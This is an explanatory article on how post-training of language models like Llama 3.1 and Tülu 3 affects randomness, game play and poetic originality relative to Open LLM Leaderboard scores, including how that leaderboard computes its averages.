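# Leaderboard scores and output diversity in base and aligned language models

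## Base models, aligned models and two kinds of test

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Before release, companies normally add post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. The result is called an aligned model, though "aligned" here does not refer to deeper values. Post-training usually raises a model's score on public benchmarks such as the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models on the Hugging Face website by their average result across several tests.

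In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) took Meta's Llama 3.1 in its base form and in four aligned versions, and asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, although 7 was already the most common. The aligned versions' answers were heavily skewed towards 7, and Meta's own aligned version gave it most of the time. Across the models they tested, a higher leaderboard score tended to go with worse results on this task and on others that need unpredictable answers.

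Picking a number takes no knowledge, and the aligned models score higher on the leaderboard than the base models. So either post-training destroys an ability that the base model had, or it leaves the ability in place but the usual prompt no longer elicits it, or the test results reflect some other change, not a lost ability. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how a model arrives at an answer and how post-training changes that process.

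### From probabilities to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A base model is trained on ordinary text by next-token prediction, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Many different words can follow the same opening, so the model does well only if its probabilities roughly match how often each continuation occurs.

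In sampling, a program produces text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, which can be computed directly for short answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for random integers, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell a number by the probability that the model stops there. Without the last factor, a model on its way to writing 17 would also count as having written 1.

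The person running the model can adjust the probabilities before each draw, most often with a setting called temperature. The model gives each token a raw score called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(logit / T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more even, lower temperatures concentrate them on the most probable tokens, and at T = 0 the program always picks the most probable token. If one token is r times as probable as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at temperature T.

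Suppose a model puts 95% of its probability on 7 and 0.5% on each of the other ten integers from 0 to 10. Then 7 is 190 times as probable as 3. At temperature 2, the ratio drops to about 14 and the share of 7 to about 58%. At temperature 5, the share is about 22%, still more than twice the 9% of an even split. This calculation makes raising the temperature look more effective than it is, because it assumes the eleven integers are the only tokens. In practice, a higher temperature also raises the probability of many thousands of tokens that aren't valid answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well models reproduce the spread of human opinion, therefore treats the choice of temperature as a compromise and uses 0.9 to limit invalid responses.

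Some output distributions are so sharp that no available temperature setting would correct them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a test with five options whose target probabilities run from 40% and 30% down to 5%. Although the prompt included these targets, the model's most probable option was more than e^16 (nearly nine million) times as probable as the second. Reducing that ratio to the target of four to three would require a temperature of about 56, but the interface allows at most 2.

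Another common setting, nucleus truncation or top-p, discards the least probable tokens before the draw. Ansari's exact calculation shows that most of the concentration in answers comes from the model's own probabilities, not from this truncation. He measures unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to other integers to make the spread even. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 for a model that always gives the same number. For integers from 1 to 30 at temperature 1, truncation at the usual level of 0.95 added a median of 0.035 to this distance.

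### What post-training changes

The standard recipe for aligning language models goes back to InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3, the base model, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable.

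Later recipes keep this outline but change the parts. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe one in unusual detail in *Tülu 3*, and they released a copy of the model from every stage. Three of the four aligned versions in West and Potts's experiment are Tülu models, and all start from the Llama 3.1 base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It uses 939,344 prompts, each with an answer from a person or a strong model such as GPT-4o. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now a good answer to an instruction. In principle, SFT can teach a range of answers just as well as pretraining can, but only where the examples contain that range.

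Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each prompt, the Tülu team collected four answers from different models, had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and paired the best-rated answer with one of the others at random. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the SFT model.

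The final stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts. Tülu 3 uses an automatic check instead of a reward model like InstructGPT's. The model answers a mathematics problem or an instruction with a testable condition, and a program awards 10 points if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A penalty discourages the model from moving away from the starting model's probabilities.

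The scores below are for the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. MATH and GSM8K both consist of mathematics problems, and those in MATH are harder. IFEval consists of instructions, and a program can check whether the model followed them.

| After stage | Training material | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 939,344 prompts with answers | 31.5 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
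| DPO | 271,409 pairs of answers | 42.0 | 84.3 | 81.1 |
| RL | about 30,000 prompts with a check | 43.7 | 87.6 | 82.4 |

These are favourable cases, since the RL stage trains on problems of these three kinds. Over all twelve tests in the team's own suite, the average rose from 60.6 to 64.7 to 65.1, although one coding test, HumanEval, fell from 86.2 after SFT to 83.9. DPO compares one answer with one other, and the RL check grades one answer at a time, so neither signal depends on how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, which is what matters for random numbers.

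Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation test. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered much of it by mixing some ordinary next-token training back in. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) confirmed the effect and found that it grew as the reward rose. Researchers in those years feared that alignment would lower benchmark scores. West and Potts describe nearly the reverse, a case in which benchmark scores rise while an ability that the benchmarks leave out declines. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) instead applies the term to the loss of variety in answers.

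### One right answer, or a spread of answers

Most benchmarks consist of single-answer tasks. Some questions have one correct answer, such as the capital of France. Others have an explicit pass condition, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, which many different texts can meet. A distributional task tests the spread of answers over many samples. Any integer in the range is a valid answer to "pick a random integer from 0 to 10", so a bias toward some numbers shows only when the question is asked many times.

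The model with 95% of its probability on 7 correctly answers "What is three plus four?" in 95 draws out of 100. It does badly when the task is to pick from eleven equally likely integers, because 7 should then come up in only about 9 draws out of 100. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.91 for eleven options. A model that gave all eleven integers equal probability would do the random-pick task perfectly but answer the sum correctly only 9% of the time.

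A good benchmark score doesn't require a narrow distribution. If a model puts 30% on the right answer to each question and 7% on each of ten wrong ones, it gets full marks on a test that takes its most probable answer, as many do. A model also computes a new distribution for each prompt, so it could in principle produce a narrow one for a sum and a flat one for a dice roll.

Whether a user should want varied answers therefore depends on the request. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) builds a framework on this point. Variation is error when the question is factual, but it is the purpose of brainstorming. Some requests call for both consistency and variety. For example, a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same correct information about drug interactions every time, and also a range of treatments to consider.

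A bare count of different answers can mislead for the same reason. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Each set of ten fell into 9.26 groups on average for the base version of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, and 3.58 for the aligned version. The paper grouped answers by shared word pairs, so one fact worded ten ways can count as several answers. It reports from an inspection of the samples that the base model's answers were meaningful and not random text. Some may still have been false, however, and on factual questions losing some of that variety may have done no harm.

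### Three meanings of "trade-off"

People who speak of a trade-off between leaderboard scores and variety may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the two scores are negatively associated across models, so a model with a higher leaderboard score will probably do worse on distributional tasks. This can be true even if post-training never harms anything. Suppose that in one lineage (a base model together with its post-trained versions), post-training raises the leaderboard score from 10 to 20 and a score for variety from 90 to 92. In another, it raises them from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 52. The four models together show a clear negative association, even though post-training improved both scores in each lineage. Conversely, post-training could reduce variety in every lineage while the association across models is positive, because the better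 base models start so far ahead on both scores.

A stronger claim is that, within a lineage, post-training causes the leaderboard score to rise and performance on distributional tasks to fall. Supporting it requires comparing a base model with its own descendants on both kinds of test. Ansari compared 15 base models with their aligned versions and found the random integers less even after post-training in all 15, which is strong evidence for the half of the claim that he measured. Even this kind of comparison leaves the cause partly open. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that a base model's answers varied and its aligned version's were nearly all the same, but notes that post-training also makes a model more competent, and that comparing two models cannot separate the two effects. A model may repeat itself simply because it has become better at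 the task. This explanation is hard to sustain for random integers, since a more competent model should produce them more evenly.

The strongest claim is that no model could score high on both kinds of test. West and Potts raise this possibility but leave it open. The claim covers every model that could be built, so a single model that scored high on both would refute it. Finding more model lineages in which post-training reduces variety would not prove it, because an untried training recipe might not have that effect.

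## Random numbers, games and poems: the experiments that reported the trade-off

West and Potts tested models on three kinds of task in which predictability is a fault: picking random numbers, playing games against an opponent who can exploit habits, and writing original poems. The models all share the same pretraining, so differences between them should come from post-training, provided each test is the same for base and aligned models.

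### Earlier tests of randomness

Researchers had already noticed that language models produce poor random numbers. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, to two decimal places. They tested four sizes of LLaMA, an early family of base models from Meta, and Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA. Alpaca's numbers were less evenly spread than its base model's.

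The same study compared two ways of collecting the numbers. For independent draws, Renda and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and computed the probability of every possible answer. For sequences, the model wrote ten numbers in a row, and each could depend on the earlier ones. Independent draws came closer to the target than sequences, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. West and Potts later found that sequences were more even than single numbers, and that larger models did worse on single numbers. The two studies used different models, and Renda and colleagues put up to ten example numbers in the prompt, which usually reduced the error. Renda and colleagues generated their sequences with a lower temperature, truncation and a penalty on repeated tokens, but used none of these for the independent draws. They warn that better settings might reverse their result.

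*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) tested language models on coin flips, a task psychologists have long given to people. Asked to flip a coin, Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 trials at temperatures from 0 to 1. When six models wrote 20 flips at a time, more than 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of human sequences. The models also switched between heads and tails too often. Eight flips of a fair coin contain 3.5 switches on average, and most models produced around 5, even at higher temperatures. People make the same error, usually to a smaller degree.

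Small changes in format had large effects on this bias. Llama 3 switched after 64.9% of flips when it separated the letters with spaces, above the 50% expected of a fair coin, but after only 38.2% when it left the spaces out. All six models were aligned, so the study couldn't show whether post-training had caused the biases. Van Koevering and Kleinberg leave that question for future work.

### Picking one number

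West and Potts studied this question with Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). Tülu-SFT and Tülu-DPO are the Tülu 3 model after the SFT and DPO stages, and Tülu-Full is the finished model. Llama-Instruct is Meta's own aligned version, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best for training.

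For single numbers, the basic instruction was "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)." West and Potts measured the unevenness of the 1,500 valid answers with Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over the eleven integers. The expected count is about 136 per integer, and a uniformly random process scores 10 on average. A model that answered 7 half the time and spread its other answers evenly would score about 3,040. If it answered 7 15% of the time, it would score about 63.

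The outputs of both base models were clearly less even than a random sample, and those of the aligned versions were worse by roughly a further factor of ten or more. Among the aligned versions, Llama-Instruct was the most uneven and Tülu-SFT the least. Every 70B model, including the base, scored worse than its 8B counterpart.

People also tend to choose 7, and Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people gave it as the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Because 7 was also the base models' most common answer, post-training seems to have strengthened a preference that pretraining had already produced. This explanation fails on longer ranges, where the base model's most probable number did not predict the aligned model's. For integers from 1 to 30, Ansari found that the most probable answer was 25 for the base 8B Llama 3.1 and 14 for Llama-Instruct. Across his 15 pairs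 of base and aligned models, 17 became more probable in 10 and less probable in 5.

### Checking the single-number result

West and Potts tested whether the 8B base model does better at this task merely because its output is noisier in general. They ran each aligned 8B model at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and chose the lowest at which its next-token distribution had at least as much entropy as the base model's. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over all options, where p is the probability of each, so eleven equally likely integers have an entropy of 2.40. After this adjustment, every aligned model's numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's.

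Matching the entropy doesn't fix the numbers because the calculation covers every token in the vocabulary, and most tokens aren't integers from 0 to 10. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on 7 and spreads the other 40% evenly over 75 unrelated words. Its entropy is also 2.40, but once the researchers discard the invalid answers, every answer left is a 7. West and Potts similarly explain their result by saying that the higher temperatures mainly moved probability to invalid outputs.

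The control counts against general noisiness as the explanation, at least for the 8B models. Allowing only the eleven valid integers would not have made the control more informative, because at a high enough temperature any model, even an untrained one, would choose among them evenly.

Discarding invalid answers can also distort a comparison at ordinary temperatures. West and Potts report removing only a small fraction of each model's outputs, so the distortion should be small in their case. Ansari's calculations show how misleading the practice can be when the fraction is large. With invalid answers discarded, the base version of Mistral-7B had a total variation distance of only 0.061 from an even spread over the integers from 1 to 30, which would have made it the most even model in his study. But it put just 2.7% of its probability on valid answers, and Ansari excluded it. The 8B Llama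 3.1 base model passes this check, with 97.9% of its probability on valid answers.

West and Potts also changed the prompt between models, and that difference is harder to dismiss. A base model may not follow a direct command, so they sometimes worded its instructions more as a context to continue. The prompt for Llama-Instruct instead began with a message describing the model as an expert at following human instructions.

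Ansari reduced this problem but could not remove it. He gave each base model two solved examples, with the answers 4 and 9, and started each aligned model's reply with "Answer: ", so that both kinds of model had to write the number at the same point. For the 8B Llama 3.1, the total variation distance was 0.107 for the base model and 0.623 for Llama-Instruct, out of a possible 0.967. The solved examples may have given the base models an advantage, since Renda and colleagues found that examples usually reduce the error. But they also gave examples to Alpaca-7B, and it still did worse than LLaMA-7B, so prompt wording probably doesn't explain the whole effect in models of this size. Ansari tested no models above 8B, so his study doesn't check the 70B results.

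### Ten numbers in a row

West and Potts also asked models for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a single answer. The earlier numbers are then in the model's context, so it can compensate for a bias towards one of them. The table gives the chi-squared values for all the integers in these sequences, where a lower value means a more even distribution.

| Size | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tülu-SFT | Tülu-DPO | Tülu-Full |
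|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 115.1 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

West and Potts report that every model came closer to an even spread than it had with single numbers. Among the 8B models, the base model was still by far the most even. At 70B, all three Tülu versions were more even than the base model, and Tülu-Full, which had the most post-training, was the most even. If even totals were all that mattered, these 70B results would contradict the claim that post-training makes models worse at randomness.

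However, checking that the integers appear about equally often is a weak test of randomness. A program that shuffled the eleven integers and wrote down the first ten would never repeat an integer within a list, so none could get far ahead in the totals. Its chi-squared value would average 1, compared with 10 for independent draws. The totals would be more even than random draws usually produce, yet anyone who had seen the first nine numbers in a list could narrow the tenth to two.

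West and Potts therefore counted the repeated integers in each sequence. Ten independent draws from 11 equally likely integers contain no repeats with probability 10/11 × 9/11 × … × 2/11, or about 0.15%. On average, about 3.2 of the ten numbers repeat an earlier one.

The most common number of repeats was three for both base models, as in a truly random sample, and zero for every aligned model. People asked to invent random sequences avoid repeats in a similar way. West and Potts also measured how far each model's full distribution of repeat counts was from the random one, and used this distance as the score when comparing randomness with leaderboard results. The base models were closest to random, followed by the Tülu-SFT models and then the other aligned versions.

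The order of the numbers was also predictable in some models. In the sequences of Llama-Instruct, Tülu-DPO and Tülu-Full, the probability of each integer depended strongly on its position in the list. The base model and Tülu-SFT showed little of this pattern. Someone who knew the pattern could often guess the next number from the first three models, even though the totals for the 70B Tülu-DPO and Tülu-Full look good.

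Single draws and sequences therefore measure different abilities. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, once with 1,000 draws in one answer and once with separate requests. The paper criticises earlier work, arguing that draws within one answer cannot establish that a model samples independently. Ansari notes that the two methods gave different results. The large Tülu models can spread out ten numbers in a list, but when asked for one number, they still give heavily skewed answers.

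### Games that reward unpredictability

A single line of code can produce a random number, so a language model's failure to supply one may do little harm in itself. West and Potts turned to games because a predictable player loses them. In game theory, a pure strategy fixes the player's move in every situation, whereas a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each possible move. *Failure to Mix* (2025) uses rock-paper-scissors as the classic example of a game that needs a mixed strategy. A player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices and chooses paper.

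Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who knows these probabilities and plays paper wins with probability r and loses with probability s, for an average gain of r − s per round. Playing rock gains s − p on average, and playing scissors gains p − r. These gains add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can come out ahead on average by playing that move. All three are zero only when r, p and s are each one third.

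For example, if a player chooses rock 50% of the time and the other two moves 25% each, the opponent's best reply is paper. Over 100 rounds, the player can expect to win 25 with scissors, tie 25 with paper and lose 50 with rock, for a net score of −25. Choosing each move a third of the time makes the expected net score zero against any opponent. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), which tests a prompting method on this game, also recommends a mixed strategy because the expected payoff stays constant whatever the opponent does.

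West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a computer program. The prompt described the game and listed the rounds already played. The program estimated the probability of each move from the model's next-token probabilities and played the move that beats the most probable one. West and Potts sampled the model's own moves at temperature 1 without truncation.

The second game was a simple form of hide-and-seek, in which the model hides in one of seven places and the program searches one of them. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A model that chose evenly among the seven places would escape six times out of seven, for a net score of 71.4.

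| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model has the best score in every column, but it still does much worse than random play. In rock-paper-scissors, the 8B base model lost almost as heavily as the player in the example who chooses rock half the time. In hide-and-seek, the program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds, compared with 14.3% for a player who hides at random. It found the 8B Tülu-Full model in 77.6% of rounds.

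Most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The exception is the 3.8-point gap between the 8B base model and Tülu-SFT in rock-paper-scissors. With 5,000 rounds per model, its standard error would be about 1.7 points if the rounds were independent, but they probably aren't, because the model sees the earlier rounds of each game. The uncertainty may therefore be larger.

The Tülu versions come from successive stages of one recipe, so their scores show when the decline happens. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 52 points at 8B and 45 at 70B, and preference optimisation lowered it by a further 32 and 36 points. In rock-paper-scissors, preference optimisation lowered scores more than supervised fine-tuning did at both sizes. The final reinforcement learning stage changed no score by much more than 5 points. In both games, every model except Llama-Instruct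 did better at 70B than at 8B, so size had a different effect than in the single-number test.

To see why the aligned models lost, West and Potts recorded the probability of each model's most probable move in every round of rock-paper-scissors. The lowest possible value is one third, and the base models were typically near one half. Every aligned model was more predictable in some rounds than the base models were in any, and the 70B Llama-Instruct sometimes put almost all its probability on one move. Aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show. West and Potts compare this to people growing more confident after a good result. They add that poor play in such games could be good for safety, because mixed strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive situations.

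### How much the adversary can tell us

The program has access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary opponent does not, so the scores measure how exploitable the model is. A person playing against it would probably win less often. Even so, the program does not take full advantage of the probabilities, because it maximises its chance of winning the current round and treats a tie the same as a loss. Against a model that plays 40% rock, 39% scissors and 21% paper, it chooses paper, which nets 1 point per 100 rounds, although rock would net 18. It also does not try to steer the model towards more predictable moves later in the game.

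The probabilities are also approximate. For each move, the program adds up the probabilities of next tokens that could begin the move's name, but the game uses the move in the model's full answer. If a model starts its answer with other words, the estimate may be wrong. Such errors tend to help the model, because an opponent with no useful information would break even in rock-paper-scissors. Base models may follow the expected format less reliably, so part of their advantage could come from these errors.

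The rock-paper-scissors results suggest this effect is small. If the probabilities are accurate, a model should lose about as often as it makes its most probable move. The base models' most probable move typically had a probability near one half, and they lost 47.9% of rounds at 8B and 49.4% at 70B. This check does not cover hide-and-seek, where the base models' lead is much larger.

The poor scores could also mean that aligned models do not understand the right strategy. *Failure to Mix* tested this with asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which each player picks one of two options. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, and unequal prizes make the best mix something other than 50–50. The models usually worked out the correct mix in their reasoning but failed to play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 jumped from one option to the other where the correct proportion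 changed gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 produced more complicated patterns that were also wrong.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures how much an opponent can gain from this failure in the same kind of game with newer models. The study chose the opponent's move using half of a model's answers and scored it on the other half, so the opponent needed no access to internal probabilities. Gains are expressed as a percentage of what the opponent would earn if both players followed the equilibrium. Without a source of random numbers, the gains ranged from 15.9% against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.2% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. With a randomiser, they fell to between −1.5% and 13.7%, and were no longer distinguishable from zero against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

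These models play far better when something else supplies the randomness, so much of their weakness seems to come from making the random draw themselves. Without results for base versions of the same models, we can't tell whether post-training caused the weakness.

### Poems and originality

Although a poem doesn't have to match any probability distribution, West and Potts included poetry because they consider originality a form of unpredictability. They tested only the 70B models, which were much better at the task than the 8B ones. They asked for four-line poems on everyday topics and kept generating until they had 20 of the right length. People then judged poems that the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tülu-Full wrote about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

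For each topic, West and Potts took five random poems from each model, 15 in all. Participants recruited through the website Prolific compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, with a separate task for each quality. This made 12 contests of 60 comparisons each, or 720 in total. West and Potts ranked the poems with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each poem a strength and assumes that a poem of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). The table shows which model wrote the top-ranked poem in each contest.

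| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all the poems were equally good, each model would win a given contest one time in three, and the base model would win all four originality contests only about once in 81 tries. That is fairly strong evidence for so small a sample. The pleasantness result is weaker evidence, because the base model would lose all four contests, as it did, about one time in five by chance. The preference wins are almost evenly split, but the rankings behind them are more informative. The base model's poems ranked lowest, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 would be the middle.

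West and Potts suggest that aligned models write pleasant poems because post-training rewards what people prefer. In their rankings, averaged over the four topics, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 exactly reversed ones. With 15 poems per topic, each average has a standard error of about 0.13. The link with pleasantness is therefore probably real, but people in this sample showed no clear preference for or against originality.

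The explanation fits Tülu-Full less well than Llama-Instruct, because Tülu's preference ratings came from GPT-4o rather than people, so any reward for pleasantness was indirect. In addition, each of two coffee poems is attributed to one aligned model in the main text and to the other in the appendix. This could change how the wins divide between Llama-Instruct and Tülu-Full, but it does not affect the base model's results.

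The contest format favours a model whose poems vary in quality. West and Potts chose it because people usually judge artists by their best work. The winner is the highest-ranked poem out of 15, so a model that writes one striking poem and four poor ones can beat a model that writes five good ones. The base model's four wins for originality therefore don't show that its average poem was more original. Each poem also took part in only about eight comparisons, which makes the winner uncertain.

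The aligned model, Llama-Instruct, began all five of its poems on sleep with "Softly", and four of them with "Softly darkness". The base model's five poems each open differently, one by calling sleep a temporary death. Llama-Instruct's repetition may have directly lowered its originality scores, because participants who see several near-identical poems are likely to find each one less original.

The judges could not check whether a poem was new compared with existing poetry. The base model's winning poem on sleep uses old-fashioned words such as "thy" and "assail" and reads like verse from an earlier century. The model's training data could include many such poems, so a reader comparing two short poems may find this verse original even if it closely follows something in that data.

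## What the leaderboard score measures, and what the correlation shows

To show the trade-off, West and Potts plotted their ten models' scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard against results on random sequences and games. The base models did best on these tasks, while the aligned models had higher leaderboard scores. But a leaderboard score is an average of six tests, so a gain on one test can raise it even when results on others fall. The models also differ in size and training, either of which could affect both the leaderboard scores and the task results.

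Hugging Face started the leaderboard in 2023, after its researchers failed to reproduce the scores that developers reported for their models. Some developers had published no code, and others had chosen prompts that suited their model. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions with the same program. Hugging Face later replaced all the original tests. Its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached human level on several of the tests, some questions contained errors, and some fine-tuning datasets included material from two of the tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

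Version 2 opened in June 2024. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models, but gives no date or reason for closing it. Hugging Face's result files for individual models have update dates from February and March 2025, so testing probably stopped around then.

### Six tests and two ways of scoring

The table summarises the settings on Hugging Face's *About* page. The third column gives the number of solved examples that precede each question, and the last gives the score that random guessing would produce.

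| Test | Content | Solved examples | What the program scores | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions about format | 0 | Written text | 0% |
| BBH | Logic, arithmetic and language puzzles | 3 | 2 to 19 fixed options | 5–50% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest school competition problems | 4 | Written text | 0% |
| GPQA | Expert questions in the sciences | 0 | 4 fixed options | 25% |
| MuSR | Puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | 0 | 2, 3 or 5 fixed options | 20–50% |
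| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many fields | 5 | 10 fixed options | 10% |

In the four tests with fixed options, the program computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, without having the model write an answer. It counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so BBH, GPQA and MuSR use a version of the score that corrects for length.

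For IFEval and MATH, the model writes a full answer. An IFEval prompt can contain several instructions, such as including a certain keyword, and a program checks each one. The leaderboard's IFEval score is the average of the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. If a model gets two prompts with two instructions each and follows three of the four instructions, these shares are 75% and 50%, and its score is 62.5. In MATH, the answer must appear in a specific format so that a program can find it and compare it with the correct one.

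All six are single-answer tasks, and none compares a model's different answers to the same prompt. A high score is therefore compatible with any amount of output diversity.

Base and aligned models also get different prompts. Post-training uses a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The leaderboard's instructions specify using this template to test instruction-tuned models and presenting the solved examples as earlier turns in a conversation. Base models get plain text. This setting may greatly affect some models' scores. In the results on Hugging Face, a Hindi-language version of Phi-4 that ran without a template scored 0.8 on IFEval, but 52.5 on BBH and 47.1 on MMLU-Pro. The missing template could explain the low IFEval score, but so could the model's training.

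### From raw scores to one average

A raw score of 30% means something different on a test with two options than on one with ten. The leaderboard therefore rescales each result so that guessing earns 0 points and a perfect result earns 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (100 − chance)

In results published by Hugging Face, ConfigurableSOLAR-10.7B got 29.87% of the GPQA questions right. Each question has four options, so chance is 25% and the model's normalised score is 100 × (29.87 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 6.49. A result below chance counts as 0, as it did for a small model that got 24.58% right. For BBH and MuSR, whose parts have different numbers of options, the leaderboard rescales each part separately and averages the results.

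The leaderboard score is the plain average of the six normalised scores. ConfigurableSOLAR scored 51.0 on IFEval, 27.5 on BBH, 0 on MATH, 6.5 on GPQA, 5.2 on MuSR and 24.1 on MMLU-Pro, for an average of 19.0.

Rescaling can change the ranking of models. Hugging Face gives an invented example with one written test and one test with two options per question. Model A scores 0 on the written test and 52 on the second, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, which puts A slightly ahead. But both models are close to guessing on the second test, so their normalised scores there are 4 and 0. The normalised averages are 2 and 5, which puts B ahead.

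Although the six tests have equal weight, they do not contribute equally to the differences between models. Across all entries, IFEval scores range from 0 to 90, but GPQA scores range only from 0 to 29.4. The gap between the best and worst GPQA scores therefore changes the average by 4.9 points, while an improvement from 30 to 80 on IFEval raises it by 8.3.

### Which scores post-training raises

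Hugging Face warned at the launch that IFEval's format tends to favour chat models over base models. It is therefore unclear how much of an aligned model's lead over its base version comes from IFEval alone.

The early results of version 2 include five suitable pairs from 01.AI, a Chinese company that released its Yi models in both base and aligned "Chat" versions. The table shows the change from base to Chat, calculated from the component scores on Hugging Face.

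| Pair | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Average | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | +5.0 | −2.4 | −0.2 | +3.4 | −3.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Yi-34B | +16.5 | +2.1 | +1.1 | −3.8 | −1.3 | −3.5 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | +25.3 | +1.7 | +9.6 | −1.6 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +6.0 | +2.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | +31.1 | +6.5 | +11.2 | −5.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +7.4 | +2.6 |
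| Yi-1.5-34B | +32.3 | +1.5 | +12.4 | −0.1 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +7.7 | +2.8 |

The average rose in all five pairs. In the two older pairs, the rise came entirely from IFEval, and the average of the other five tests fell. In the three Yi-1.5 pairs, IFEval accounted for about 70% of the gain and MATH for most of the rest. On the other four tests, the Yi-1.5 Chat models gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average. So a higher leaderboard score after post-training can mean that a model has become better at following formatting instructions and solving mathematics problems, but has changed little on the other tests.

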